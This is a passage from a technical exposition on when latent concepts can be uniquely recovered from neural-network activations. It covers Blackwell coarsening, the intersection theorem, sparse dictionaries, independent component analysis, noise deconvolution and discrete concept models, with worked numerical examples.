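The function τ translates one analyst's concept values into the other's. It must combine two allowed functions, as in the formula, and it must turn one model's concept distribution into the other's. The main theorem of *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) is that a model's ambiguities are exactly the transformations that meet both conditions. These transformations form the intersection of two sets, one that depends only on the allowed functions and one that depends only on the allowed concept distributions.

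In the example, both analysts take the concept to be standard normal, so τ must leave that distribution unchanged. Flipping the sign of every value does this, as do many more complicated transformations. But if g and g′ must be increasing, τ is increasing too. The only increasing function that leaves the standard normal unchanged is τ(c) = c, so the analysts agree on the concept's value for every input. Xi and Bloem-Reddy extend this result to several concepts with a known distribution. The analysts still agree if the first coordinate of Z increases with the first concept and depends on nothing else, the second coordinate increases with the second concept and otherwise depends only on the first concept, and so on.

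Two classical linear models show that the ambiguity depends on both sets. In factor analysis, Z is a matrix G times a list of concepts, plus noise, and the concepts are independent standard normals. Rotating the concepts leaves their distribution unchanged, and G can be changed to undo the rotation, so the data don't determine the axes. Stretching a concept isn't allowed because its variance would no longer be one. Independent component analysis uses the same formula, but the concepts have unknown, non-normal distributions. Stretching a concept is then allowed, but rotating the concepts isn't, because it would make them dependent.

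This theory already allows for some noise, provided that the noise has a fixed distribution and that different noise-free distributions remain different once it is added. Most discrete observations don't meet these conditions. For example, if the observation is 1 with probability g(C) and 0 otherwise, the data determine only the average of g(C), as with the bag of coins when each coin is tossed once.

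### A concept distribution and a mixing kernel

Squires and Ravikumar describe a model by a pair (Q, K), where Q is the distribution of the concepts and K is the mixing kernel. Drawing a concept from Q and then an activation vector from K produces the activation distribution, which they write as KQ. When everything is discrete, the posterior, which serves as the concept extractor, gives concept value c the probability

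K(z given c) Q(c) / (KQ)(z)

once we have seen the activation vector z.

With finitely many possibilities, Q is a column of probabilities, K is a matrix with one column per concept value, and KQ is ordinary matrix multiplication. Their smallest example has two concept values and two possible activations, u and v. With u in the top row and a semicolon between rows, the model is

K = [2/3 0; 1/3 1],  Q = (3/4, 1/4).

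Concept value 1 produces u with probability 2/3, and value 2 always produces v. Value 1 has probability 3/4, so the probability of u is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. We can call this the one-sided model, because only value 1 has a random outcome.

In the exact model, value 1 always produces u and value 2 always produces v, so the kernel is the identity matrix. If each value has probability 1/2, the activations again split evenly between u and v, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models.

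Their posteriors differ, however. After u, both models give value 1 probability 1. After v, the one-sided model gives value 1 probability (1/3 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, while the exact model gives it probability 0. So the two extractors disagree on half of all inputs. Renaming the values doesn't remove the disagreement, because it can't change a probability of 1/2 to 0 or 1.

### Moving randomness from the kernel to the concepts

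The umbrella story shows how two such models can be related. The weather randomly affects the neighbour's decision to take her umbrella, and her decision then determines what we see. If we take the weather as the concept, we have to put the randomness in the kernel. Taking the decision as the concept instead makes the kernel exact and moves the randomness into the concept's own distribution.

Squires and Ravikumar call this relation Blackwell coarsening, after work from 1953 in which Blackwell compared experiments in a similar way. A model (Q, K) is coarser than (Q′, K′) if there is a matrix of probabilities T, or more generally a kernel from one set of concepts to the other, such that

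Q′ = TQ and K = K′T.

In the umbrella story, T is the neighbour's habit: the probability of each decision in each kind of weather. In the small example, the one-sided model is coarser than the exact one. K′ is the identity there, so T is the same matrix as K, and TQ is (1/2, 1/2) as required. Coarser and finer models always produce the same data, because

KQ = (K′T)Q = K′(TQ) = K′Q′.

So every model is coarser than a trivial one in which the concept is the activation vector itself and the kernel changes nothing. Because this trivial model always accounts for the data exactly, an analyst who places no limits on the concepts and kernels can never show that mixing is stochastic.

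Models with the same data need not be related in this way. Consider a symmetric model in which both concept values have probability 1/2 and the kernel is

[3/4 1/4; 1/4 3/4].

It also splits the activations evenly. One model is coarser than another only if each column of its kernel is a weighted average of the other kernel's columns. The two concept values produce u with probabilities 2/3 and 0 in the one-sided model, and 3/4 and 1/4 in the symmetric model. No average of 3/4 and 1/4 is as low as 0, and no average of 2/3 and 0 is as high as 3/4, so neither model is coarser than the other. Solving for T anyway gives an entry of −1/2 in one direction and −1/8 in the other, which can't be probabilities.

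| Model | Probabilities of values 1 and 2 | Probability of u under each value | Posterior of value 1 after u | Posterior of value 1 after v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 3/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Exact | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Symmetric | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

### One noise rule for every kernel

Each of these three kernels is an invertible matrix, so an analyst who knew the kernel could recover the concept distribution from the activation distribution. Squires and Ravikumar call such a kernel measure-separating, meaning that different concept distributions always produce different activation distributions. The ambiguity arises because the analyst doesn't know the kernel, and the candidates add different amounts of noise.

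One solution is to fix the noise rule and leave only its inputs unknown. A class of kernels is Blackwell reducible if every kernel in it works in two steps. First, a function φ maps each concept value to a distinct point in an intermediate space. Then a base kernel B, shared by the whole class, turns that point into a random activation vector. The function φ may vary from model to model. B must be measure-separating for all the distributions over intermediate points that can arise.

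In the bag of coins, φ maps each type of coin to its bias, and B is the toss of a coin with that bias. If the bag has at most k types, B becomes measure-separating once each coin is tossed 2k − 1 times.

Three other classes matter here:

- **Deterministic mixing.** The intermediate point is the activation vector itself, and B does nothing.
- **Normal noise with a known covariance.** The intermediate point is the noise-free activation vector, and B adds the noise. B is measure-separating because we can divide out the Fourier transform of the noise, as with normal components of known variance.
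- **Mixtures of normals.** The intermediate point is a mean together with a covariance, and B draws from the normal distribution with those parameters. B is measure-separating here only because a finite set of labels produces finitely many points. Continuous mixtures of normals would not be identifiable.

The one-sided and exact kernels can't belong to the same Blackwell reducible class. The one-sided model would put probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 on two intermediate points, and the exact model would put probability 1/2 on each of two points. These distributions differ no matter where the points are, but B would have to turn both into the same even split between u and v.

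### The intersection theorem

Suppose that two models from a Blackwell reducible class, with functions φ and φ′, produce the same activation distribution. Since B is measure-separating, they must also produce the same distribution over intermediate points. Each intermediate point that occurs comes from exactly one concept value in each model. We can therefore match the concept values that lead to the same point:

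τ(c) = φ′⁻¹(φ(c)).

The map τ is the translation from the deterministic theory, with φ in place of g. It turns Q into Q′. It also matches the kernels, because c and τ(c) lead to the same intermediate point and B acts on that point identically in both models. Squires and Ravikumar conclude that each model is a Blackwell coarsening of the other. Randomness can no longer move between the kernel and the concepts, because τ pairs the values one to one.

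The posteriors then match too. If one model gives rain a probability of 66% after we see an umbrella, the other gives 66% to the concept value that corresponds to rain.

The remaining ambiguity consists of the translations τ for which the assumptions allow both the resulting concept distribution and the resulting kernel. By the intersection theorem, if all of these translations belong to some group of harmless changes, such as relabelings, then the model is identifiable up to those changes.

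The theorem requires φ to be continuous. All allowed concept distributions must also give probability zero to the same sets of values, so that the same concepts can occur in every model. Finally, the constraints on Q and K must be separate, meaning that any allowed concept distribution can be combined with any allowed kernel.

### Mixtures of normals

Let the concept be a label from 1 to d, where each label has positive probability and a different normal distribution over activation vectors. The class is Blackwell reducible, so τ is a one-to-one map from the d labels to themselves. The model is therefore identifiable up to relabeling.

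Identifiability up to relabeling is less useful when the label stands for several concepts at once. Suppose that two yes-or-no concepts, whether a sentence is in French and whether it is a question, determine which normal distribution its activation vector is drawn from. The four combinations of answers then give a mixture of four normals. By the theorem, the four components can be recovered up to relabeling, but most of the 4! = 24 relabelings scramble the concepts. One of them, for instance, produces a "concept" that is present only in French questions and non-French statements. Only 8 keep the original concepts, up to their order and which answer counts as yes.

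Assuming that the concepts are independent usually removes the other 16. If 30% of sentences are French and 20% are questions, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Question | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Not French | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Two yes-or-no concepts are independent exactly when the products along the two diagonals of such a table are equal. Here both products are 0.0336. No other way of splitting the four numbers into two pairs gives equal products, so every scrambled version would have dependent concepts. But if both concepts had probability 1/2, all four combinations would have probability 0.25, and the concepts would remain independent under all 24 relabelings.

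### Sparse dictionaries

In the usual model behind sparse autoencoders, the activation vector is Z = GC. The dictionary G is a matrix with one column per concept, and C is a vector of d concept values, at most s of them nonzero. The number of concepts d may be larger than p, the number of coordinates in Z.

With more columns than coordinates, two different lists of concepts can produce the same activation vector. Suppose a network represents each colored shape as the sum of a vector for the color and a vector for the shape, and the dictionary has separate columns for red squares, blue circles, red circles and blue squares. Then

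red square + blue circle = red circle + blue square,

so the activation vector doesn't reveal which pair of shapes is in the picture.

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. For the dictionary of colored shapes, it is at most 4. Two different lists with at most s active concepts each differ in at most 2s places, so if they gave the same activation vector, some set of at most 2s columns would be linearly dependent. A spark greater than 2s therefore guarantees that no two such lists give the same activation vector. Any p + 1 vectors in p dimensions are dependent, so the spark can exceed 2s only if s is at most p/2.

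We can see why the condition also identifies the dictionary by taking s = 2. Every activation vector then lies in a plane spanned by two columns of G, and with unlimited data we can recover these planes. Two planes that share a column meet in the line along that column, while any other two meet only at the origin. The lines where planes meet therefore give the directions of the columns, leaving only their lengths and signs unknown.

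Squires and Ravikumar put the same argument in terms of τ. τ must be linear and must turn lists with at most s active concepts into other such lists, so it must send each concept's axis to a single axis. Sparse dictionaries are therefore identifiable up to the order, scale and sign of the concepts. The result goes back to a 2006 paper by Aharon and coauthors.

The theorem assumes that every set of at most s concepts has a positive probability of being the active set. With 1,000 concepts and s = 3, there are more than 166 million such sets. Real concepts may break this assumption, since some combinations never occur and some concepts appear only together.

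*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that, with k active concepts and no noise, k + 1 random samples for each possible set of k concepts are enough with probability one. For three active concepts out of 1,000, that is about 665 million samples. The result is also stronger in that competing dictionaries don't have to satisfy the spark condition.

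Not every combination has to occur. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) gives an example in which the concepts form a square grid and only the rows and columns appear as active sets. With 100 concepts, there are 20 combinations of ten instead of about 17 trillion. These are enough because each concept is the only one shared by its row and column. The guarantee also covers noisy data, but its bound on the number of samples is still about 3 × 10¹⁵ for this grid.

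Whether the unknown scale matters depends on the analyst's task. Xi and Bloem-Reddy define a task as identifiable if all observationally equivalent models give the same output. Testing whether two concepts are independent is identifiable, since rescaling a concept doesn't affect independence. The output does change if the task is to add 2 to a concept and compute the new activation vector. An equivalent model that doubles the concept's values also halves its column, so adding 2 moves the activation vector only half as far. Researchers who steer a network by changing a concept should therefore report the change in the activation vector.

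Training a sparse autoencoder does not normally enforce the spark condition, so the guarantee applies only if someone checks the dictionary afterwards.

### Independent concepts

Linear independent component analysis also assumes Z = GC, but with no more concepts than coordinates, and all the concepts can be active at once. It relies on the concepts being statistically independent rather than on sparsity.

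Some ambiguity is unavoidable. As Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, one can reorder the concepts, shift them by a constant if the model has an offset, or multiply a concept by a number and divide its column by the same number. Squires and Ravikumar leave out the offset and give every concept variance one. A linear translation that keeps the concepts uncorrelated with variance one must be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

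If the concepts are all normal, every rotation is allowed, because rotating independent standard normals produces independent standard normals. Other distributions behave differently. Let C₁ and C₂ be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and rotate them by 45 degrees to get

(C₁ + C₂)/√2 and (C₁ − C₂)/√2.

The new variables still have variance one and are still uncorrelated. But in each sample, exactly one of them is zero, so they are dependent. An analyst who requires independence can therefore reject this rotation.

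*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) introduced the general condition for this to work, which is that at most one concept is normal. The proof uses Darmois's theorem that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is normal. If a rotation or reflection does more than reorder the concepts and change their signs, at least two old concepts each appear in more than one new concept. If the new concepts were independent, both of those old concepts would be normal, which the condition rules out.

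The model is identifiable up to the order and sign of the concepts, as in the version of Comon's theorem in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024). Squires and Ravikumar state that it is identifiable up to relabeling, but this omits the signs. Replacing C₁ with −C₁ and reversing the sign of the first column of G changes neither the data nor the independence and variance of the concepts. An interpreter therefore can't tell from the data whether a high value means that a property is present or absent.

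The proof also shows that if several concepts are normally distributed, only those can mix with one another, and the rest are still identifiable up to order and sign.

This depends on G being linear. If G could be any invertible function, we could convert two independent concepts with continuous distributions to standard normals, rotate them, and convert them back. The new concepts would be independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each would combine both originals.

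The table shows which part of the framework does most of the work in each application.

| Model | Main step of the proof | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of different normals | Showing that the base kernel is measure-separating | Order of the labels |
| Sparse dictionary with spark above 2s | Finding the translations that the kernels allow | Order and scale of the concepts, including sign |
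| Linear independent component analysis with variance one | Finding the translations that the concept distributions allow | Order and sign of the concepts |

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof for mixtures of normals takes only a few lines because Yakowitz and Spragins had done the difficult part in 1968. Their linear independence theorem implies that the base kernel is measure-separating. Uniform distributions are linearly dependent, so their base kernel is not measure-separating. The framework shows where the proof fails but doesn't provide a way to fix it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call their theory "descriptive rather than constructive" because someone still has to work out the two sets for each new model, as with the extension.

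The stochastic cases that Squires and Ravikumar work out are also fairly narrow, involving either a single label or noise of a known form. The deterministic theory could already handle suitable noise of a known form, so the main addition is the mixture. Mixtures with unknown components don't fit the deterministic theory, which requires all allowed functions to have the same set of possible outputs.

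A neural network may need a more general model, in which many concepts are present at once, each changes the probabilities of various activations, and the form of the noise is unknown. The intersection theorem could cover such a model, but someone would first have to find a suitable base kernel and prove that it is measure-separating. A model can sometimes be identifiable even when the noise isn't fully known. Forré proves this for linear mixing with normal noise of unknown covariance, when no concept contains an independent normal part.

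Some sparse autoencoders fall outside the theorem for a different reason, which is that the theorem needs separate restrictions on the concept distribution and the dictionary. Requiring these autoencoders' simple encoders to recover the concepts exactly restricts the two jointly. Squires and Ravikumar suggest treating the encoder as an approximation to the true inverse instead of as an assumption about the data.

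They also assume that the analyst knows the exact activation distribution and that some model in the class matches it. They leave open what happens when no model matches exactly, for example when the components are only roughly normal.

Data from several known conditions can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose again that Z = g(C) for an unknown invertible function g. The concept is N(0, 1) under normal conditions and N(1, 1) after some intervention, and the analyst knows both distributions. Under normal conditions alone, the sign of the concept is ambiguous, because τ(c) = −c leaves N(0, 1) unchanged. With both conditions, τ has to preserve the two distributions at once, and so it must also preserve the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. This is c − 1/2, which gives

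τ(c) − 1/2 = c − 1/2,

so τ(c) = c, and the ambiguity disappears even though g may be nonlinear.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) extends the intersection theorem to data of this kind. In its main example, each condition tilts the concept distribution in an unknown direction. If the directions span the whole concept space, the concepts are identifiable up to an invertible linear transformation and a shift. If they span only part of it, the guarantee covers only the part of the concepts that lies in those directions. Stronger results known for particular models, such as recovery of the individual concepts, still require the separate arguments that earlier researchers developed for each model.

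Two models that agree on every observed condition can still disagree on a new one, because the new condition could tilt the concepts in any direction without affecting the data already collected. The models must agree if the tilt depends linearly on known properties of the condition and the new condition's properties are a weighted sum of the observed conditions' properties, with weights that add up to one and may be negative.

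## Telling concept variation from noise

Suppose that an activation vector is the sum of an exact part and a random part:

Z = g(C) + ε.

The function g is unknown but one-to-one, and the noise ε is independent of the concept C. We see only the sum Z = g(C) + ε, whose variation comes partly from the concept and partly from the noise. How well we can separate the two depends mostly on what we know about the noise.

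### Dividing out known noise

The characteristic function φ_X(t) of a random number X is the average of e^(itX). It is the Fourier transform of the distribution of X, and it determines that distribution. For a sum of independent parts, the characteristic functions multiply. Writing S for g(C), we have

φ_Z(t) = φ_S(t) φ_ε(t).

If the noise is normal with known covariance Σ, then φ_ε(t) = exp(−tᵀΣt/2), which is never zero. We can therefore divide by it to get φ_S, which determines the distribution of g(C). Squires and Ravikumar give this proof for any known noise whose characteristic function has no zeros. We then still have to recover C from g(C), which is a deterministic problem.

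For example, let C be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let g leave it unchanged, and let the noise have variance 1. Then φ_Z(t) = cos(t) exp(−t²/2). Dividing by exp(−t²/2) leaves cos(t), and only the distribution of C has this characteristic function.

We can still recover φ_S if φ_ε has only isolated zeros. Uniform noise on (−1, 1), for example, has the characteristic function sin(t)/t, which is zero at π, 2π and so on, but characteristic functions are continuous, so we can fill in φ_S at those points from its values nearby. The method fails if φ_ε is zero on an interval. Noise with density (1 − cos x)/(πx²) has the characteristic function 1 − |t| for t between −1 and 1, and zero everywhere else. The signal S could have this same density, or it could be 0 with probability 1/2 and kπ with probability 2/(π²k²) for each odd integer k. These two signals have the same characteristic function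 between −1 and 1, so adding the noise to either one gives the same distribution, although one signal is continuous and the other discrete.

With a finite sample, dividing also magnifies errors. For normal noise of variance 1, φ_ε is 0.011 at t = 3, so the division multiplies any error in φ_Z by 90, and by almost 3,000 at t = 4. A million observations give φ_Z to within about 0.001, which is accurate enough at t = 3 but useless at t = 4. The fine detail of a distribution shows up at large t, so noise hides it first. Assuming the wrong noise distribution is worse, because the error of such an estimator can then grow without limit. *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy, 2020) cites Meister for this result.

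As with the bag of coins, knowing the population isn't enough to identify the value in a single case with certainty. In the example with values +1 and −1, the posterior probability of +1 is only 73% when the activation is 0.5.

### Two theorems that begin with this step

We cannot recover C from g(C) without further assumptions if g can be any reversible function. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) solve this by assuming that we also observe a condition u for each observation, such as a class label or a time period. Given u, the concepts are independent, and k statistics describe how each concept's distribution changes with u. If a concept is normally distributed and its mean and variance both change with u, then k = 2 and the statistics are the concept's value and its square.

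The proof first divides out the noise and then takes the logarithm of the density of g(C) under each condition. This logarithm includes a term for how g stretches and squeezes space, but the term is the same under every condition, so it cancels when we subtract the log-density under one condition from that under another. The remaining differences are linear in the concepts' statistics. Two models with the same data must have the same differences, so a linear map plus an offset relates the two models' statistics.

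For n concepts, the theorem requires at least nk + 1 suitably different conditions, or 21 for ten normal concepts whose means and variances change. If k is at least 2 and g is smooth, the linear map only reorders the concepts, and each learned concept is a function of a single original one. But if the concepts are normal and only their means change, rotations remain possible, so each learned concept can still be a mixture of several original ones.

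In a simulation with five concepts and 40 conditions, the correlation between the true and learned concepts averaged more than 0.95. Three methods that ignored the conditions did not recover the concepts.

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) does not require u to be observed. It assumes that C follows a finite mixture of normals, with an unknown number of components, and that g is piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of linear pieces with offsets, as in a neural network that replaces negative numbers with zero. The noise distribution is again assumed to be known.

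In a region where g is affine and reversible, the density of g(C) is a piece of a normal mixture. Normal mixtures have analytic densities, so even a small piece determines the rest, and the identifiability of finite normal mixtures then applies. How much we recover depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| In some region, each output of g has only one input, and almost no output has infinitely many | The distribution of C, up to an invertible affine map |
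| Also, the concepts are independent within each component, and between some two components each concept's variance changes by a different factor | The distribution of C, up to the order, scale and shift of the concepts |
| In either case, g is also continuous and reversible everywhere | The function g as well, up to an affine map |

The function g(c) = |c| fails the first condition because every positive output has two inputs. If c comes from a mixture of three equally likely normal components with a common variance, |c| has the same distribution whether the means are −2, −1 and 3 or −2, 1 and 3, but no shift or rescaling turns one set of means into the other.

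Kivva and colleagues trained a model of this type ten times on images of handwritten digits, from different starting points. The concepts learned in different runs had an average correlation of about 0.7 on a strict measure and more than 0.9 on a looser one. Their theorems do not cover dictionaries with more concepts than activation coordinates, and the researchers consider identifiability unlikely in that case without stronger assumptions.

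Analysts seldom know the noise level and usually estimate it along with the other parameters. In *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories*, Letzelter, Courrier and colleagues (2026) learn a separate noise variance for each health marker, but their identifiability proof holds those variances fixed.

One could instead treat the noise as extra concepts and make the mixing deterministic. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025) mention this option for experiments that shift the concepts, such as switching off genes, but warn that it makes their main condition harder to meet. It seems to make the condition impossible to meet, because the experiments must shift the concepts, which now include the noise, in every direction, and by definition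 they don't shift the noise.

### When the noise level is unknown

Two explanations of the same activations show what can go wrong. In both, g leaves the concept unchanged and every variable is normally distributed with mean zero.

| | More noise | Less noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the concept | 1 | 1.5 |
| Variance of the noise | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distribution of Z | N(0, 2) | N(0, 2) |
| Average of C when Z = 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
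| Variance of C when Z = 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

No amount of data can distinguish the two, yet they give different readings of the concept on almost every input.

The same exchange is possible with any concept. Normal noise of variance σ² is the sum of two independent normal parts with variances δ and σ² − δ. If we count the first part as belonging to the concept, the concept becomes more variable and the noise weaker, but Z stays the same. This is a case of Blackwell coarsening. If we move all the noise into the concept, the model becomes deterministic. So if the allowed concept distributions include every distribution produced this way, the data can only set an upper limit on the noise variance. For N(0, 2), the noise variance could be anything from 0 to 2.

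This is why Kivva and colleagues need to know the noise. If g is linear, part of the normal noise can be moved into their normal mixture by increasing the variance of every component. For example, components N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) with noise variance 1 give the same data distribution as components N(−2, 1.5) and N(2, 1.5) with noise variance 0.5.

A concept with finitely many values can't contain a normal noise component. Suppose two such concepts, with different noise levels, produced the same data distribution. Removing the smaller noise from both would leave one concept with the same distribution as the other plus some normal noise. This is impossible, because a sum with normal noise has a continuum of possible values and each concept has only finitely many. The noise levels must therefore be equal, and so must the concept distributions.

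The proof works for any class of concepts with no independent normal part, the condition Forré uses for linear mixing. Bounded concepts meet this condition because a normal part would make them unbounded. Concepts with a Laplace distribution also meet it. Their characteristic function, 1/(1 + t²) in the standard case, shrinks more slowly than that of any normal distribution, but if they had a normal part, it would shrink at least as fast as that part's characteristic function.

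A finite concept can still nearly absorb noise. The eleven normals in the example from Moitra and Valiant's proof correspond to a concept with eleven evenly spaced values, which can be mistaken for a normally distributed concept unless the sample is enormous. A concept with two close values is also hard to detect if we don't know the noise variance, as the comparison of one normal with two showed.

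### Using several measurements

The arguments above assume that the noise is normally distributed. If it can have any distribution, we can't even tell from a single measurement which part of the sum is the concept and which is the noise, because swapping them gives the same sum.

A second measurement of the same concept, with independent noise, helps distinguish the two explanations in the table. If Z₁ = S + ε₁ and Z₂ = S + ε₂, the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂ is the variance of S, which is 1 under the first explanation and 1.5 under the second.

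Gassiat and colleagues prove a much more general result. They divide the measurement into two blocks and assume only that the noise is independent of the signal and independent between the blocks. The signal's two blocks must depend on each other, and its tails must be lighter than those of a normal distribution. The data then determine the distributions of both the signal and the noise, up to a shift. If each block of the signal has only two values, dependence between the blocks is enough. In general, the result requires a stronger condition, which rules out some signals that still contain independent noise of their own.

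The condition on the tails excludes the normal distribution because a normal signal can't always be separated from normal noise, even when the signal's two blocks are dependent. Suppose the blocks are normal with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and each has normal noise with variance 1. Raising both signal variances to 1.5 and lowering both noise variances to 0.5 leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

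With repeated measurements of one signal, the dependence condition holds automatically, so only the tail condition remains. For bounded signals, the estimator converges as fast as an earlier one that required partial knowledge of the noise.

Running a neural network twice on one input normally gives the same activation vector, so repeated measurements might instead come from two inputs that share a concept, such as two paraphrases of a question. The theorem would apply only if everything else that affects the activations varied independently between the paraphrases, but paraphrases usually share a subject and a style.

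The noise may also depend on the concept. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard approach to Hu and Schennach (2008), who assumed that the observation splits into three blocks that are independent given the concept. Under this assumption, the eigenvalue calculation we used for three medical tests also works for continuous concepts, with functions in place of matrices.

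Li and colleagues ask what happens when the three blocks are not quite independent. In their example, the concept is a patient's lung cancer and the observation is a chest X-ray. How deeply the patient inhales may depend on the disease and affects many parts of the image at once, so the parts stay correlated among patients with the same disease state. They treat this correlation as a small disturbance of the eigenvalue problem. They prove that if the disturbance is small compared with the gaps between the eigenvalues, the learned concept is a one-to-one function of the true one. Otherwise, they show that the error is at most proportional to the disturbance.

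The estimated probabilities can be wrong even when recovery is one-to-one. In the earlier example of three medical tests, if the first two have a correlation of about 0.17 among the sick, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.208 instead of 0.7 and 0.2, so the two groups remain separate. But the calculation gives a disease rate of 28.8% instead of 30%, and the first test's detection rate among sick patients comes out as 93.3% instead of 90%.

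The exact result also needs gaps between the eigenvalues, so it suits a concept with a few distinct values. If the concept is continuous and the eigenvalues vary smoothly with it, there are no gaps and only the error bound applies. An analyst can't compute this bound from the data alone, because it depends on how strongly the blocks are correlated given the unobserved concept.

### Discrete concepts that act together

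The models so far add noise to the result of an exact function. When the outputs are yes-or-no, each concept may instead have its own chance of taking effect. In a noisy-OR network, each concept that is present has an independent chance of switching an output on, and the output stays off only if none of them does. A small "leak" probability allows for causes outside the model.

Suppose the concept "French" switches an output on with probability 0.8, the concept "question" does so with probability 0.5, and the leak is 0.1. As before, 30% of sentences are French and, independently, 20% are questions.

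| French | Question | Share of sentences | Output off | Output on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.24 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.82 |
| No | Yes | 0.14 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.06 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09 | 0.91 |

The output is on for 38.4% of sentences. When it is on, the probability that the sentence is a question rises from 20% to 34%. If we then learn that the sentence is French, that probability drops to 22%, because the sentence being French already explains why the output is on. So the two concepts are independent across all sentences but become dependent once we know the output is on.

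Diagnostic models in educational testing instead combine skills by an exact rule and add randomness only to the final answer. A student who has every skill a problem requires solves it unless she slips, and any other student solves it only by a lucky guess. With a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2, a problem that requires two skills has a success rate of 0.9 for students with both and 0.2 for everyone else.

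A single output can't identify either model, but several can if the links between concepts and outputs follow a suitable pattern. Suppose two outputs depend only on whether the sentence is French, two depend only on whether it is a question, and the fifth is the one in the table. Pairing each French output with a question output gives two blocks. If every output responds to its concept, each block has Kruskal rank 4 over the four combinations of concepts. The fifth output has a different probability for each combination, so its Kruskal rank is 2. The three ranks sum to 10, the minimum Kruskal's theorem requires for four labels.

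In general, K concepts are identifiable if each has two outputs that depend only on it, the remaining outputs can together distinguish any two of the 2ᴷ combinations, and every combination occurs. The concepts need not be independent. The links between concepts and outputs also prevent the scrambling of concepts seen earlier in mixtures of four normals. An output that depends only on French has one probability for the two combinations with French and another for the two without it, so we can tell which combinations to pair.

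We can use the noisy-OR rule to sort the combinations even if every output depends on both concepts. Suppose we know the four probabilities of "off" but not which combination each belongs to. Under the rule, the probabilities for "neither" and "both" have the same product as the other two. In the table, 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.18 × 0.45 = 0.081, and no other pairing gives equal products. "Neither" has the highest probability of "off", and the value paired with it belongs to "both". We still can't tell which concept is which, but everything else is determined.

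The problem that requires two skills couldn't serve as the fifth output, because three of the four combinations have the same success rate. Adding a third single-skill problem for each skill would satisfy Kruskal's condition, but that condition is sufficient, not necessary. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, cite work by Xu (2017) and by Gu and Xu (2020) that studies these models directly and uses restrictions on the responses to establish identifiability.

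The links between concepts and coordinates matter more when we have no rule, such as noisy-OR, for how the concepts combine. Kivva and colleagues consider several discrete hidden variables that affect a set of continuous ones. They note that we can't recover the joint distribution of the discrete variables if one of them affects only continuous variables that another also affects. For instance, if every coordinate that responds to questions also responds to French, the two concepts are not separately identifiable.

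We can stack such models, with each layer of concepts serving as the outputs of a smaller layer above it. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) does this with layers of yes-or-no variables. Its identifiability conditions imply that each layer is smaller than the one below, which we should expect because the pattern above requires at least 2K + 1 outputs for K concepts. With that pattern, 100 outputs could support at most 49 concepts, which could support at most 24 at the next level and 11 at the one after that. The paper also gives an estimation procedure that can handle the number of concept combinations, which exceeds a million for 20 concepts.

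Sparse autoencoders have the opposite shape, with many more learned features than activation coordinates, so these theorems can't justify interpreting those features as separate concepts with random effects.

### Continuous concepts and many yes-or-no outputs

Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their theorem also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Cui and Xu show that yes-or-no outputs don't give exact identifiability when the concept distribution is unrestricted and no conditions are observed.

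In their model, a list of continuous concepts c produces p outputs that are independent given c. Output j is on with probability f(βⱼ + αⱼ·c), where f is a known increasing function, such as the logistic curve. The coefficients αⱼ and βⱼ and the distribution of the concepts are unknown.

For almost every choice of coefficients, we can change them slightly and adjust the concept distribution so that all 2ᵖ output patterns keep exactly the same probabilities. Cui and Xu's example has one standard normal concept. They change a single βⱼ and compensate by reshaping the normal curve between −1 and 1. The new distribution can also keep the same mean, variance and higher moments, up to any chosen order. This is possible because matching these probabilities and moments imposes only finitely many constraints, while a smooth density can change in infinitely many ways. The result does not cover concepts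 with a known, finite number of values, which can still be identifiable.

The ambiguity shrinks quickly as outputs are added. Cui and Xu prove that two sets of coefficients that fit the same data differ by at most

C exp(−c(log p)²),

where C and c are positive constants, after allowing for a rotation of the concepts. This falls faster than any power of p. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants, but if C were 1 and c were 0.1, the limit would be 0.12 for 100 outputs, 0.008 for 1,000 and 0.0002 for 10,000.

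With many outputs, we can set a few aside and estimate the concept from the rest, with an error of order 1/√p. The concept is then almost observed, so we can estimate the coefficients of the outputs we set aside from how they vary with it. The remaining uncertainty about the concept introduces an error, which Cui and Xu reduce by adding correction terms. The coefficients of these terms grow, so adding more helps only up to a point, and the best number of terms is proportional to log p. This gives the square of the logarithm in the bound.

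The bound on the ambiguity in the concept distribution shrinks more slowly, like 1/√p, where p is the number of outputs, so going from 100 outputs to 10,000 reduces it only by a factor of ten. Consistent estimates of the coefficients and the distribution are still possible if the numbers of observations and outputs both grow.

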